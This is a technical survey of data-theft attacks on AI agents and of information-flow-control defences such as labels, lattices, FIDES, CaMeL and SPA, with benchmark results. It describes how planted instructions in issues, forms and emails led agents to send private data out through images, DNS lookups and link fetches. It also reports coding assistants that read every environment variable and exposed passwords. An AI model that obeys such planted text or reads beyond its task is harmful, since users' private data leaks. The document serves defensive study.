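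Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* states that anything in Copilot's context could have leaked, including the chat history and any files it had fetched. It reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, but says readers' organisations were very likely at risk because of Copilot's default settings. Both can be true, because a vulnerability can exist without anyone exploiting it. Both companies have an interest in the matter, since Microsoft sells Copilot and Aim Labs recommends its own product as protection.

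Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to take data from a production system, but Willison lists demonstrations against products from 2023. Aim Labs makes the narrower claim that EchoLeak was the first zero-click attack on a widely used product that did not depend on specific user behaviour or restrict which data could leave.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack through the server that connects agents to GitHub, even though the software worked as designed. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on many public projects. An agent that read an issue planted by an attacker could take information from the user's private projects and, as Willison explains, publish it in a proposed code change.

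heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* notes that the agent works through the user's account, which gives it access to the private projects. Every permission check could therefore pass. The researchers told DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* that developers could avoid the problem by checking each action before approving it. They suspected, however, that many users chose to always allow the agent's actions.

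SalesBleed used the public web forms that many companies have for sales enquiries. Salesforce saves each enquiry as a customer record, so an attacker could plant instructions in a record by filling in the form. When an agent in Salesforce's Agentforce product later processed the record, it followed the instructions and searched for other customers' data. The attacker's text looked like internal information because it was by then stored in the company's own database.

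Poireault (2026) reports in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that Zenity Labs, which found the flaw, demonstrated it with company names and deal sizes. Zenity said the attack could have requested anything the agent's query tool could reach, but this doesn't show how much data anyone took.

Atlassian's Rovo is an agent that works with Jira, a task tracker, and Confluence, a document store. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* shows that text in an uploaded file could make Rovo send tickets and documents to an outside website. The attack worked even when an administrator had disabled web search for the whole organisation. That setting removed the search tool but not the tool that opens search results, which would open any address the agent had written itself.

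These attacks leave few signs for the user. PromptArmor found no evidence of the attack in the chat when the user returned to it, and Reddy and Gujral note that a victim of EchoLeak would have seen only what looked like a broken image. A lack of customer complaints is therefore weak evidence that nobody exploited the flaws, and the vendors' own logs would be better evidence.

### Software faults without injected text

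In July 2026, four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days. One attack, by the company Manifold Security, targeted Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant waits for a click before it starts one of nine built-in tasks, but does not check whether the click is real (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). Another browser extension could forge the click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar.

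Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical if the user had let Claude act without asking. The attack fits the trifecta poorly because, although the assistant has access to private data, the attacker does not need to hide instructions in anything the model reads. The built-in task is legitimate, so even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would carry it out, since nothing checks who gave the command.

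The second fault was in a feature meant to prevent prompt injection. GitHub's server has an optional lockdown mode that checks who wrote each piece of public content before the agent sees it. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package*, when several people used one server over the web, it stored the information for these checks in a shared cache. The cache kept the credentials of the first person to connect, and the server used those credentials to run everyone else's lockdown queries.

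If Leila connects first and Daniel second, the server would check Daniel's content using Leila's access rights. This could produce the wrong decision about what to hide, or reveal something about a project that only Leila may see. The fault does not involve the model, and it can occur without an attacker, hostile text or an outside destination. Similar cache failures can occur in any software with several users, and the usual remedy is to keep each user's credentials separate.

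Aikido, a security vendor, reports another fault in the same mode. The server could misjudge whether an author had permission to change a project, which might let a malicious user's text through the filter. Version 1.0.3 of the server fixed this.

### Disclosure without an attacker

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *'I leaked secrets'* that a coding assistant exposed passwords, some of them live, during a routine code review. The assistant could not find its configuration file, so it read all of the computer's environment variables, settings that often include passwords. The article also describes an assistant that exposed production passwords and human resources tokens by repeatedly reading entire configuration files over ten sessions.

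In such a case, if another company runs the model, the passwords leave the computer with the agent's next request to it, even if the agent never emails anyone or opens a website. Whether this counts as a leak depends on what the companies have agreed, but either way the assistant did not need every password to look for one file.

The evidence for this case has limits. TechRadar files the article under NordLayer, a security vendor, and the headline relies on a confession the agent generated. A language model's account of its actions can be false, so a log of its tool calls would be more reliable.

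*AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports another case, PixelLeak, in which agents left screenshots containing companies' sensitive data publicly accessible. A search of text files for passwords would miss any that appear in a screenshot.

The trifecta fits all five injected-text cases. It does not fit these disclosures or the two software faults, but Willison meant it as a warning about data theft by an attacker. Removing untrusted content from an agent would not stop it from copying too much, as *MCPHunt* also showed with harmless tools. The trifecta also does not cover attacks that damage data instead of stealing it, since those do not need a way to send data out.

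### What the repairs changed

A fix can act where untrusted text enters, where the agent gets private data, or where data leaves. Most of the fixes in these cases acted where data leaves.

| Product and date | Place | Change | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, after EchoLeak (2025) | Entry | Removal of some links and images from outside content; options to exclude outside messages | Data leaving by other exits, as ReLeak later showed |
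| GitHub's server, August 2025 | Exit | A block on credentials in tool calls involving public projects | Copying private text that is not a credential |
| GitHub's server, December 2025 | Entry | Content cleaning by default; optional lockdown mode | Injection through a trusted contributor's content |
| Agentforce, September 2025 | Exit | A block on output to untrusted addresses | SalesBleed, which evaded the address filter |
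| Agentforce, August 2026 | Exit | A fix for the gap in the address filter | Strangers' text entering through forms |
| Copilot, after ReLeak (2026) | Exit | Separate patches for three exits | Attacks through exits not yet found |
| Rovo, when PromptArmor published | None | None | The demonstrated attack |

GitHub first addressed how data leaves the agent, then how untrusted content enters it. An August update by GitHub (2025) added scanning for secrets in tool calls that involve public projects. The scan can recognise an access token, but private source code or a colleague's salary has no standard format to search for. A December update by GitHub (2025) introduced lockdown mode and let users enable only the tools they need. Turning off the tools for publishing changes would block the route by which data left in Invariant Labs' demonstration, though another tool could provide a new one.

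According to GitHub's documentation, when lockdown mode is on, the only public content the agent sees is from people who have permission to change the project. This blocks malicious issues planted by strangers along with their genuine bug reports. Maintainers of popular public projects may therefore lose the most by turning it on, because they receive the most text from strangers.

Salesforce has a similar problem because its web form is meant to collect text from strangers. In 2025 it fixed a flaw called ForcedLeak by stopping agents from sending output to untrusted addresses, according to TechNadu's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data*. In June 2026, Zenity reported another flaw, SalesBleed, which bypassed the filter for such addresses by using the DNS lookup that computers perform to find a website. Salesforce completed the fix on 18 August.

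Copilot has had the longest series of repairs. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, a month before Aim Labs published the details. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft then removed certain links and images from external content and added options to keep external messages away from Copilot. They argue that strictly separating external from internal text could have blocked the attack. Their example is to wrap external text in tags and tell the model not to obey it, but this is not a strict separation, because the model still reads everything in one context.

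The company Varonis later found more leaks in Copilot products. The Next Web describes two, Reprompt and SearchLeak, that required one click from the victim. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reports a third, CoSnitch, which also planted text in Copilot's memory.

On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The team behind them had also found EchoLeak and had since joined Cato Networks. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes how each attack got data out. In the first, Microsoft's Bing service fetched an image from an address that contained private data. In the second, Copilot saved the data in a link inside a document, and Microsoft's background software later opened the link. In the third, a program that Copilot ran bypassed the restrictions meant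 to keep it off the network.

Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed the third on 17 September and the others in mid-November. According to Faisal's introduction, Microsoft said no customers were affected, but the article itself says only that Cato knows of none. That is a weaker claim, because Cato cannot inspect every customer's records.

EchoLeak and the first ReLeak attack both used a Microsoft service to forward a request. A list of approved sites does not stop this kind of leak if a site on the list will contact any other address. Each new Copilot feature, such as creating files or running code, added a possible route for leaks that earlier fixes did not cover. Attaching a restriction to the private data could prevent leaks through routes nobody had thought to list, but only if the software checks the restriction wherever data can leave.

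## Information-flow control: labels, lattices and noninterference

Information-flow control attaches a restriction to data and checks it wherever the data could end up. Researchers developed the theory in the 1970s and early 1980s, largely for military computers shared by people with different security clearances. The theory provides a rule for labelling anything a program computes from labelled data, and a precise definition of a system that leaks nothing. Both apply to agents, although a language model makes the labels much coarser.

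### The confused deputy

On shared military computers, permission checks could not prevent leaks through Trojan horses, which are programs that secretly do something their users would not have chosen. According to Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction*, operating systems could usually protect users' programs from one another, but they couldn't stop someone with a low clearance from using a Trojan horse to trick a Top Secret user into releasing information. The Trojan horse runs with the victim's permissions, so the system cannot distinguish its actions from those of an authorised user reading one file and writing another.

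A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate authority and uses it on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The agent in the GitHub attack was a confused deputy. Access control could not stop the attack because the agent's user was allowed both to read the private project and to post in public. To detect such an attack, the software has to track that the post depends on private code and that the request came from a stranger. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, Denning (1976) separates the right to access information from the right to pass it on, and argues that a practical system has to control both.

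### Levels of secrecy and trust

*Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) models the military rules for secrecy. Each file has a classification, such as secret, and a set of need-to-know categories, such as the projects it concerns. Each running program has a clearance and a set of categories. It may read a file only if its clearance is at least as high as the file's classification and its categories include all of the file's. The usual slogan for this rule is "no read up" (Portland State University course slides, 2008).

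The rule does not cover writing, so a Trojan horse with a high clearance could copy a secret file into an unclassified one. Bell (1974), in a later volume of *Secure Computer Systems*, explains that the system's record of the second file's level would then be wrong, and the system would lose control of the information. The \*-property (pronounced "star property") prevents this by letting information move to higher levels but not to lower ones. It gives each program a current level. The program may read files at or below that level, append to files at or above it, and both read and change files only at exactly that level.

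Ken Biba's 1977 model reverses these rules to protect integrity. A program may read only data at or above its own integrity level, and write only to data at or below it. For example, a payment program could not read a stranger's web page. Biba proposed three policies. According to Young's *Modeling Integrity*, only this one, called strict integrity, had much lasting influence.

The other two policies are closer to how agents work. Under the low-water mark policy, a program may read anything, but its integrity level then drops to that of the least trusted data it has read. Under the ring policy, a program may read anything and keeps its integrity level. According to course slides from Purdue University, the ring policy assumes that the program processes its inputs correctly. An agent that reads strangers' emails and keeps all its tools depends on the same assumption, which prompt injection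 breaks.

### The lattice

A single scale of levels can't express every restriction. For example, a medical record and a bank record may both be private without either being more secret than the other. Denning covers such cases with a set of labels, an order on them and a way to combine them.

Let *A* ⊑ *B* mean that information with label *A* may flow to a place with label *B*. The order must meet three conditions:

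- *A* ⊑ *A*, because information may stay where it is.
- If *A* ⊑ *B* and *B* ⊑ *C*, then *A* ⊑ *C*. Otherwise a program could get around a ban on copying from *A* to *C* by copying through *B*.
- If *A* ⊑ *B* and *B* ⊑ *A*, then *A* = *B*. If information may flow in both directions, one of the labels is redundant.

The join, *A* ⊔ *B*, is the label for anything computed from data labelled *A* and *B*. It is the least restrictive label to which both may flow. In symbols, *A* ⊑ *A* ⊔ *B* and *B* ⊑ *A* ⊔ *B*, and if *A* ⊑ *C* and *B* ⊑ *C*, then *A* ⊔ *B* ⊑ *C*. Denning argues that the join has to be at least as restrictive as *A* and *B*, because otherwise a program that may not store *a* somewhere could set *b* to zero and store *a* + *b* there instead. A finite set of labels with this order, a join for every pair and a lowest label forms a lattice.

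The rule for an allowed flow follows from these definitions. Let ℓ(*x*) be the label of *x*. A program may write a value computed from *x*₁, …, *xₙ* to a place *b* only if

ℓ(*x*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(*xₙ*) ⊑ ℓ(*b*)

In one of Denning's examples, each label is a set of topics drawn from medical, financial and criminal. Information may flow only to a place whose label includes all of its topics, so a report that draws on medical and financial records can go only to a place whose label includes both. The same approach can protect a combination more strictly than its parts. A company could let one department read a list of names and another read a list of salaries, while only human resources sees which salary belongs to whom.

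### Readers and writers

For an office assistant, a confidentiality label can be the set of people who may read the data. A label with fewer readers is more restrictive, so the join of two labels is their intersection.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example in which Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One is from Priya and previews the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the sales but isn't authorised to see them yet. Once the agent has read both, anything it writes has the label

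{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Marco is not in this set, so the agent must ask Alex before sending Marco a summary of the two emails or any other reply. If Priya had copied Marco in, the label would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could reply. The check applies even when there is no attacker. It does not depend on whether the reply mentions the sales, so it would also block a reply that only thanked Marco for writing.

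An integrity label can be the set of people who could have written the data. Costa and colleagues join such labels by taking their union, because anyone who could have changed either source could have influenced the result. If only Priya could have written one email and only Marco the other, their summary has the label

{Priya} ∪ {Marco} = {Priya, Marco}

If only Alex and Priya may direct a payment, the payment should not depend on this summary.

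| Label | Join | Check before an action |
|---|---|---|
| People who may read the data | Intersection | Every recipient is in the set |
| People who could have written it | Union | Everyone in the set has authority over the action |

A system can combine the two kinds of label into a pair and join each part separately. In the GitHub attack, the stranger's bug report is untrusted and public, while the code in the private project is trusted and private. Their join is untrusted and private, and Microsoft describes a policy that stops an agent with this label from posting in public. This addresses the confused deputy problem because the check depends on where the information came from as well as whose account the agent is using. An agent that works only on public projects, or only on private ones, can continue uninterrupted.

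### Implicit flows in a program

A program can reveal a secret without copying it. In this two-branch program, `resigned` is secret and `on_rota` is public:

```
if resigned then on_rota := no
else on_rota := yes
```

Anyone who sees `on_rota` can tell whether Leila has resigned. To prevent such implicit flows, Denning requires that information from the condition be allowed to flow to everything any branch could change. Here, the rule requires ℓ(resigned) ⊑ ℓ(on_rota), which does not hold, so the program is not secure.

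It is not enough to track only the branches that run. Denning shows this with a program by the computer scientist J. S. Fenton, in which *a* is secret and *b* and *c* start with public labels:

```
b := false; c := false
if not a then c := true
if not c then b := true
```

Suppose the system updates a variable's label only when the program assigns it a value.

| Step | If *a* is true | If *a* is false |
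|---|---|---|
| `if not a then c := true` | Nothing happens: *c* stays false and public | *c* becomes true and secret |
| `if not c then b := true` | *b* becomes true, with a public label | Nothing happens: *b* stays false and public |

In both cases, *b* ends up equal to *a* but has a public label. The system did not account for what an observer can learn from an assignment that did not happen. In Denning's solution, a compiler finds every variable that a branch could change and raises its label whether or not the branch runs. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (1977) describes how a compiler can verify a program's flows before the program runs.

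The leak remains if one process runs the first test and a later process runs the second, as long as both can access *c*. This is a delayed, implicit flow, and a similar one could occur in an agent's shared memory. If the assistant saves a note only when nobody on a team has resigned, it can infer from the missing note in a later session that someone has.

### Noninterference

These rules govern the steps inside a program. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) instead defines security by what users can observe. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

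Let *w* be a sequence of commands from all users, and *p*(*w*) the same sequence with the commands of group *G* removed. Let out(*w*, *u*) be what user *u* sees after *w*. Group *G* does not interfere with group *G*′ if, for every sequence *w* and every user *u* in *G*′,

out(*w*, *u*) = out(*p*(*w*), *u*)

Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, give an equivalent idea in terms of two runs. Let *q* be the system, *i*₁ and *i*₂ two sequences of inputs, and pub(·) the part that belongs to the unauthorised observer. Noninterference requires that

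pub(*i*₁) = pub(*i*₂) implies pub(*q*(*i*₁)) = pub(*q*(*i*₂))

Noninterference requires that an observer see the same outputs from any two runs that differ only in their protected inputs. Suppose Daniel asks for the autumn rota twice, once with Leila's resignation in the personnel database and once without it. If the two rotas differ, the assistant violates noninterference, even if neither rota mentions the resignation. A language model can give different replies to identical inputs, so for an agent the definition has to compare the probabilities of each output.

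Goguen and Meseguer's definition of noninterference excludes conclusions that users draw from information they are allowed to have. For example, if Daniel is allowed to see when Leila is busy, he might guess the reason from a regular Tuesday appointment. The definition covers timing only if the model of the system treats timing as an output. Developers of the early operating system Multics describe on the site Multicians how a Trojan horse could signal through timing despite the \*-property, because it used the computer only in permitted ways.

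Strict noninterference would be impractical for most agents. Costa and colleagues write that enforcing it would essentially mean blocking every tool that may write public data once an earlier tool may have read secret data. An assistant that had checked Leila's calendar could no longer send an outsider a meeting invitation, even if the invitation contained only an agreed time.

### Explicit secrecy

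Costa and colleagues instead aim for explicit secrecy, which restricts direct flows of data but allows information to escape through the choice of action. Let *g* be the effect on stored data of one particular sequence of steps, and let *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂ mean that two sets of stored data have the same public parts. If the agent can follow that sequence from *d*₁, explicit secrecy requires that for every *d*₂

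*d*₁ ≈ *d*₂ implies *g*(*d*₁) ≈ *g*(*d*₂)

This test holds the steps fixed and checks whether different secrets would produce different public data. The two-branch rota program passes because one branch always writes "no" and the other always writes "yes", so the output doesn't vary with the secret once the branch is fixed. But the choice of branch still reveals the resignation.

In an agent, the corresponding choice is which tool to call. If the assistant books a taxi only when a calendar entry is for a medical appointment, the taxi company can learn something from the mere fact of a booking. A single yes-or-no choice is enough to reveal a resignation, and a series of choices can reveal more, though Costa and colleagues call the information that escapes this way limited. Explicit secrecy also leaves out side channels such as timing and network message size. Costa and colleagues defend it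 as a practical compromise and note that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on Android phones, use it too.

### Label creep

A join is never less restrictive than the labels that go into it, so labels tend to become more restrictive as a program runs. This is called label creep. Suppose the office assistant reads the reason for Leila's appointment, which only Leila may see, and then Daniel's salary record, which only Daniel and Ruth may see. The combined label is

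{Leila} ∩ {Daniel, Ruth} = ∅

Nobody may now receive anything the assistant writes from that context, even a café's opening hours.

Giving each value its own label slows this down, because a program then joins only the labels of the values it uses. Some systems that Denning reviews can also lower a storage location's label when less restricted data replaces its contents. An agent can similarly start a new task with an empty context and a low label, but the shared-variable example shows that this is safe only if the system also controls what the old task leaves in shared state.

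Enforcing a label can itself leak information. Denning points out that when a file's label rises, some users lose access to it, and the file's disappearance can be a signal to them. A program could also communicate a secret number by attempting that many forbidden operations, if the program's owner can read the log of blocked attempts. If the office assistant tells Daniel that it can't share the rota because the rota depends on confidential personnel records, Daniel learns that those records contain something relevant to the rota.

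### Relaxing a label on purpose

Useful systems therefore need exceptions. Declassification deliberately makes a confidentiality label less restrictive. For example, a program might show Leila's colleagues only "busy from 10 to 11" from her calendar entry. Endorsement deliberately raises an integrity label. For example, a program might endorse a supplier's address from a web page after finding the same address in the company's own directory.

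An early form of declassification exempted trusted programs. Bell allowed some programs to ignore the \*-property if they had been shown not to cause the kind of leak it prevents. Goguen and Meseguer considered it unnecessarily dangerous to leave such programs unrestricted. They preferred to specify exactly how each one may interact with the rest of the system and then verify that it complies. In the calendar example, this means allowing a program to release only an entry's times, instead of trusting the whole assistant with the entry.

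A system can also base exceptions on how much information an answer can carry. FIDES, the agent system built by Costa and colleagues, can use a separate model to answer a yes-or-no question about untrusted text and record that the answer holds at most one bit. A policy may then let the answer influence an action that the text itself is not allowed to influence. The one-bit limit prevents the text from supplying a new instruction or address, but if the question is whether to pay an invoice, an attacker who controls the answer can still trigger the payment.

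Declassification creates another opportunity for a confused deputy, because an attacker may trick the agent into releasing data. Robust declassification therefore allows a release only if untrusted data did not influence the decision. Microsoft gives a sample policy for an agent that posts messages in a team channel:

1. If the context is trusted, the agent may post.
2. If the context is untrusted but every member of the channel may read the content, the agent may post.
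3. Otherwise, the software asks the user and names the people who would gain access.

This policy protects against attackers better than against the model's own mistakes. If it were applied to email and the system treated colleagues' emails as trusted, the agent could send Priya's sales figures to Marco without asking Alex. Costa and colleagues say that a release from a trusted context can be assumed to be intentional, but a model can also misread a trusted request. To stop the leak to Marco, the system has to check the readers in every context.

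### When a language model does the computing

Exact label tracking breaks down in a language model, because any part of the context may affect any word of the reply. Unless the system can establish that some part had no effect, the safe rule is to give the reply the join of all the input labels. For messages *m*₁, …, *mₙ* and tool descriptions *T*,

ℓ(reply) = ℓ(*m*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(*mₙ*) ⊔ ℓ(*T*)

This rule covers more than copied text. If Leila's resignation is in the context when the assistant writes the rota, the rota gets a label that keeps it from Daniel, even if the rota doesn't mention her resignation. But the rule can't label a message that the model decides not to send. A compiler can list what each branch of Fenton's program might change, but there is no such list of everything a model might have written.

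The rule also makes label creep severe. Costa and colleagues describe a less cautious method by Siddiqui and colleagues, which identifies the messages that influenced a reply and regenerates the reply from those alone. The new reply is about as useful as the original and may have a less restrictive label.

The result is only as reliable as the labels on the inputs. Costa and colleagues normally treat the user's messages as trusted and public, which would be wrong if Ruth pasted part of a personnel file into a request. Labels can also be wrong when they are based on where data is stored rather than who wrote it. Microsoft reports that GitHub's server can label everything from a private project as trusted, but a private project may contain text that somebody copied from a stranger, just as Salesforce's internal records contained text from a public web form.

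Even with accurate labels, if an agent puts every tool result into one context, that context's label will soon block much of the agent's work. The join covers only what the model reads, so a designer can keep the label low by keeping restricted data out of the planner's context.

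## Agents that enforce flow labels

The simplest agent with flow labels puts everything in one context and gives that context a single label. Costa and colleagues call it a basic planner. The context starts out trusted and public. When a message labelled ℓ arrives, the planner adds it to the history and updates the context's label *c*:

*c* ← *c* ⊔ ℓ

Every tool call the model then writes has the label *c*, and the software checks that label against a policy before running the tool. A common policy allows consequential actions, such as payments or bookings, only when the context is trusted.

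Suppose Ruth asks the office assistant to find the caterer's latest email and then book the meeting room for Friday at noon. The email comes from outside the company, so reading it makes the context untrusted, and the assistant is no longer allowed to book the room. This happens even if the email is harmless and Ruth's request already contained every detail of the booking.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

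In 2023, Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern as a remedy. The planner has tools but never reads untrusted text. The software stores such text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. If the task requires reading the text, the planner passes the name to a quarantined model, a language model with no tools. A hidden instruction may fool the quarantined model, but that model can't send an email or make a payment. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), the original pattern also lets the planner see tightly restricted answers, such as one category from a fixed list.

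In CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025), the planner writes a complete program from the user's request before any tool runs. *SPA* explains that each value in the program carries a record of its origin and of who may receive it, and that CaMeL checks this record against a policy for each tool. Because the planner never sees tool results, a malicious result can't change the program, but the planner also can't revise the program when a result is unexpected.

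FIDES keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the planner chooses each step after the previous one has finished. It hides a tool result in a variable only if the result would make the context's label more restrictive. For example, the planner could read a meeting time directly from a trusted, public calendar. The planner can also read a hidden variable, but the context then takes on the variable's label.

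### Three emails, step by step

Suppose Daniel asks the assistant to summarise the three newest emails in the mailbox and send the summary to Leila. FIDES would handle the request as follows.

1. The software labels Daniel's request trusted and public, and the context starts with that label.
2. The planner requests the three emails. Reading mail is not a consequential action, so the software runs the tool. It labels the text of the emails untrusted and records who may read each one, namely its sender and recipients.
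3. FIDES compares the label ℓ of each part of the result with the context's label *c*. If ℓ ⊑ *c*, the part goes into the context. Otherwise, FIDES stores the part and its label in a variable and shows the planner only a name, such as `emails`. The context's label does not change.
4. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise `emails`. FIDES expands the variable, replacing the name with the stored text, but only in the quarantined model's input. It stores the answer in a new variable, `summary`, labelled with the join of the labels of the context and the emails.
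5. The planner requests a message to Leila with `summary` as its text, and FIDES expands that variable too. The call and the choice of recipient are trusted, because the planner made both decisions without seeing the emails. The text of the message keeps its own label.
6. The software checks the call against its policies before sending the message.

There are two policies. The trusted-action policy requires the call and the recipient to be trusted, which they are. The permitted-flow policy requires

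*R* ⊆ *S*

where *R* is the set of people who will receive the message and *S* is the set of people who may read its text. If Leila also received all three emails, she is in *S* and the call passes. If Ruth sent one of them to Daniel alone, Leila is not in *S* and the call fails this check.

A system can require a tool call to satisfy both policies or only one. Kolluri and colleagues require only one for tools that send data out, so Leila would receive the summary of Ruth's private email. Requiring both would stop that message until somebody approved it.

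Neither policy checks whether the summary is accurate. Costa and colleagues point out that an email could make the quarantined model write an empty summary. A stricter policy could also require the message text to be trusted, but it would block every summary of untrusted mail.

### When the next step depends on the text

Daniel's request needs the same tool calls whatever the emails contain. Costa and colleagues call such a task data independent. A task is data dependent if the right calls vary with the data. For example, Daniel might ask the assistant to create a calendar event if any of the emails requests a meeting. The planner then needs information from the untrusted text, but if it opens the emails, the context becomes untrusted and the assistant is no longer allowed to create the event.

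FIDES addresses this by limiting the form of the quarantined model's answer. The planner queries that model about whether there is a meeting request, and the software restricts the output to yes or no. The planner opens only that answer. If it is yes, the planner has the quarantined model extract the date and participants into another variable, then passes that variable to the calendar without opening it.

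FIDES adds the type of an answer to its label, ordered by how much information the type can carry:

yes or no ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ free text

A policy can then place fewer restrictions on a yes-or-no answer than on free text. Each answer carries only one bit, but twenty of them can distinguish 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 cases, enough to identify any six-digit code.

The type label doesn't count these answers. By the join rule, combining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label, so a context with twenty answers is labeled no riskier than a context with one. The software could enforce a limit on the total by counting answers separately, since Costa and colleagues note that policies can also cover the history of a run. Even a strict limit would leave the event's details open to manipulation. The policy in this example does not check the arguments, so a stranger's email could decide who gets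 the invitation.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, with attacks planted in the data the agent reads. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on it with GPT-4o. The attacks succeeded 152 times against an unprotected agent, 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks turned off, and never with the checks on. Most of the protection in this test therefore came from hiding the text.

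The researchers counted zero successful attacks against FIDES. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three, but the researchers rejected them after inspecting the runs. In general, they did not count an attack if the policy allowed the action or if the planted text changed only the wording of an answer. The result shows that no attack broke the policies, but planted text could still affect what the user read.

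The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks that each agent completed without an attack.

| Agent, using GPT-4o | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic planner with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

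FIDES with checks completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four environments, compared with 42% for the basic planner with checks and 84% for the unprotected agent. Much of the loss came from GPT-4o's difficulty using variables, since FIDES completed only 61% even without checks. With the reasoning model o1, which like GPT-4o is now old, FIDES's lead over the basic planner with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

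Other failures were intended. About 43% of the banking and Slack tasks are data dependent, compared with 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is also what an attacker would want.

Hiding data can also make an agent act on too little evidence. In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transactions' descriptions, so the planner judged by the amounts alone, called a large payment suspicious and changed the password. AgentDojo counted the task as a success.

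CaMeL also completes fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss at up to 30% on AgentDojo for systems of this kind, including CaMeL and FIDES. In *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026) found that CaMeL did much worse with GPT-5.6 Sol than with the older GPT-5. They also cite a result of 0% for CaMeL on AgentDyn, a set of 60 tasks that often require unexpected steps, and attribute it to CaMeL's inability to revise a plan.

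### Fewer requests for approval

Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to labelled agents. In practice, an agent without labels often has to ask a person before each consequential action, whereas a labelled agent needs to ask only when an action breaks a policy. They therefore measure how many tasks an agent completes with at most *k* approvals each:

TCR@*k* = (tasks completed with at most *k* approvals) / (all tasks)

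Earlier studies compared a labelled agent at *k* = 0 with an unprotected agent at unlimited *k*. In the table, every agent has the same limit on *k*, uses o3-mini and is tested on AgentDojo.

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Approvals across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No labels, approval for every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Basic planner with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
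| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

Prudentia extends FIDES by telling the planner the current labels and each tool's policy, so that the planner can avoid steps that would need approval. Before opening a variable, the planner must explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it expects to make next. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%).

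Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a text instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once, and the agent can do all ten without asking again.

This helps with approval fatigue, where people who see too many requests start approving them without reading them. The software decides when a request is necessary, so an attacker can't get the model to skip one. But endorsement also makes each decision more important. If the user overlooks a planted instruction in the email, every later action based on it runs from a trusted context. The tests involved no users and assumed that a person would approve legitimate actions and stop attacks. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the approval screen to future work.

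On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use websites, planted text diverted an unprotected agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. It never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. These tasks suit the method unusually well, because the agent only had to comment on or upvote a post and never needed to read the untrusted text.

### Labels that outlast a task

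A label that disappears at the end of a task can't prevent a flow in a later task. *SPA* gives the example of an invoice that contains an attacker's bank account. The agent stores the invoice on Monday, and on Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay it. The payment matches the user's request, but the money would go to the attacker.

SPA, the system in that paper, stores each result with its label. Later planners see only a description of the result, such as "invoice details from Monday's request". SPA retrieves the value only while a plan is running, and the value keeps its original label. The bank account is therefore still untrusted on Tuesday, and the software rejects a payment that uses it.

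For each request, the planner writes a complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step, and the software checks the entire plan before any tool runs. This lets SPA track some implicit flows that FIDES does not cover. If a plan contains a branch, every step inside it receives the label of the condition:

*b*′ = *b* ⊔ ℓ(condition)

where *b* is the label that applied before the branch and *b*′ is the label that applies inside it. A plan that dropped Leila from the rota if the personnel database listed a resignation would give that database's label to the step that dropped her. This applies Denning's rule for branches, which is possible here because the plan lists them in advance.

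The tests used GPT-5.4 nano on AgentDojo and on a new version that splits each task into several requests.

| Test | Label checks | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request | Off | 0.4% | 53.0% |
| One request | On | 0.0% | 29.0% |
| Several requests | Off | 0.3% | 62.5% |
| Several requests | On | 0.2% | 35.3% |

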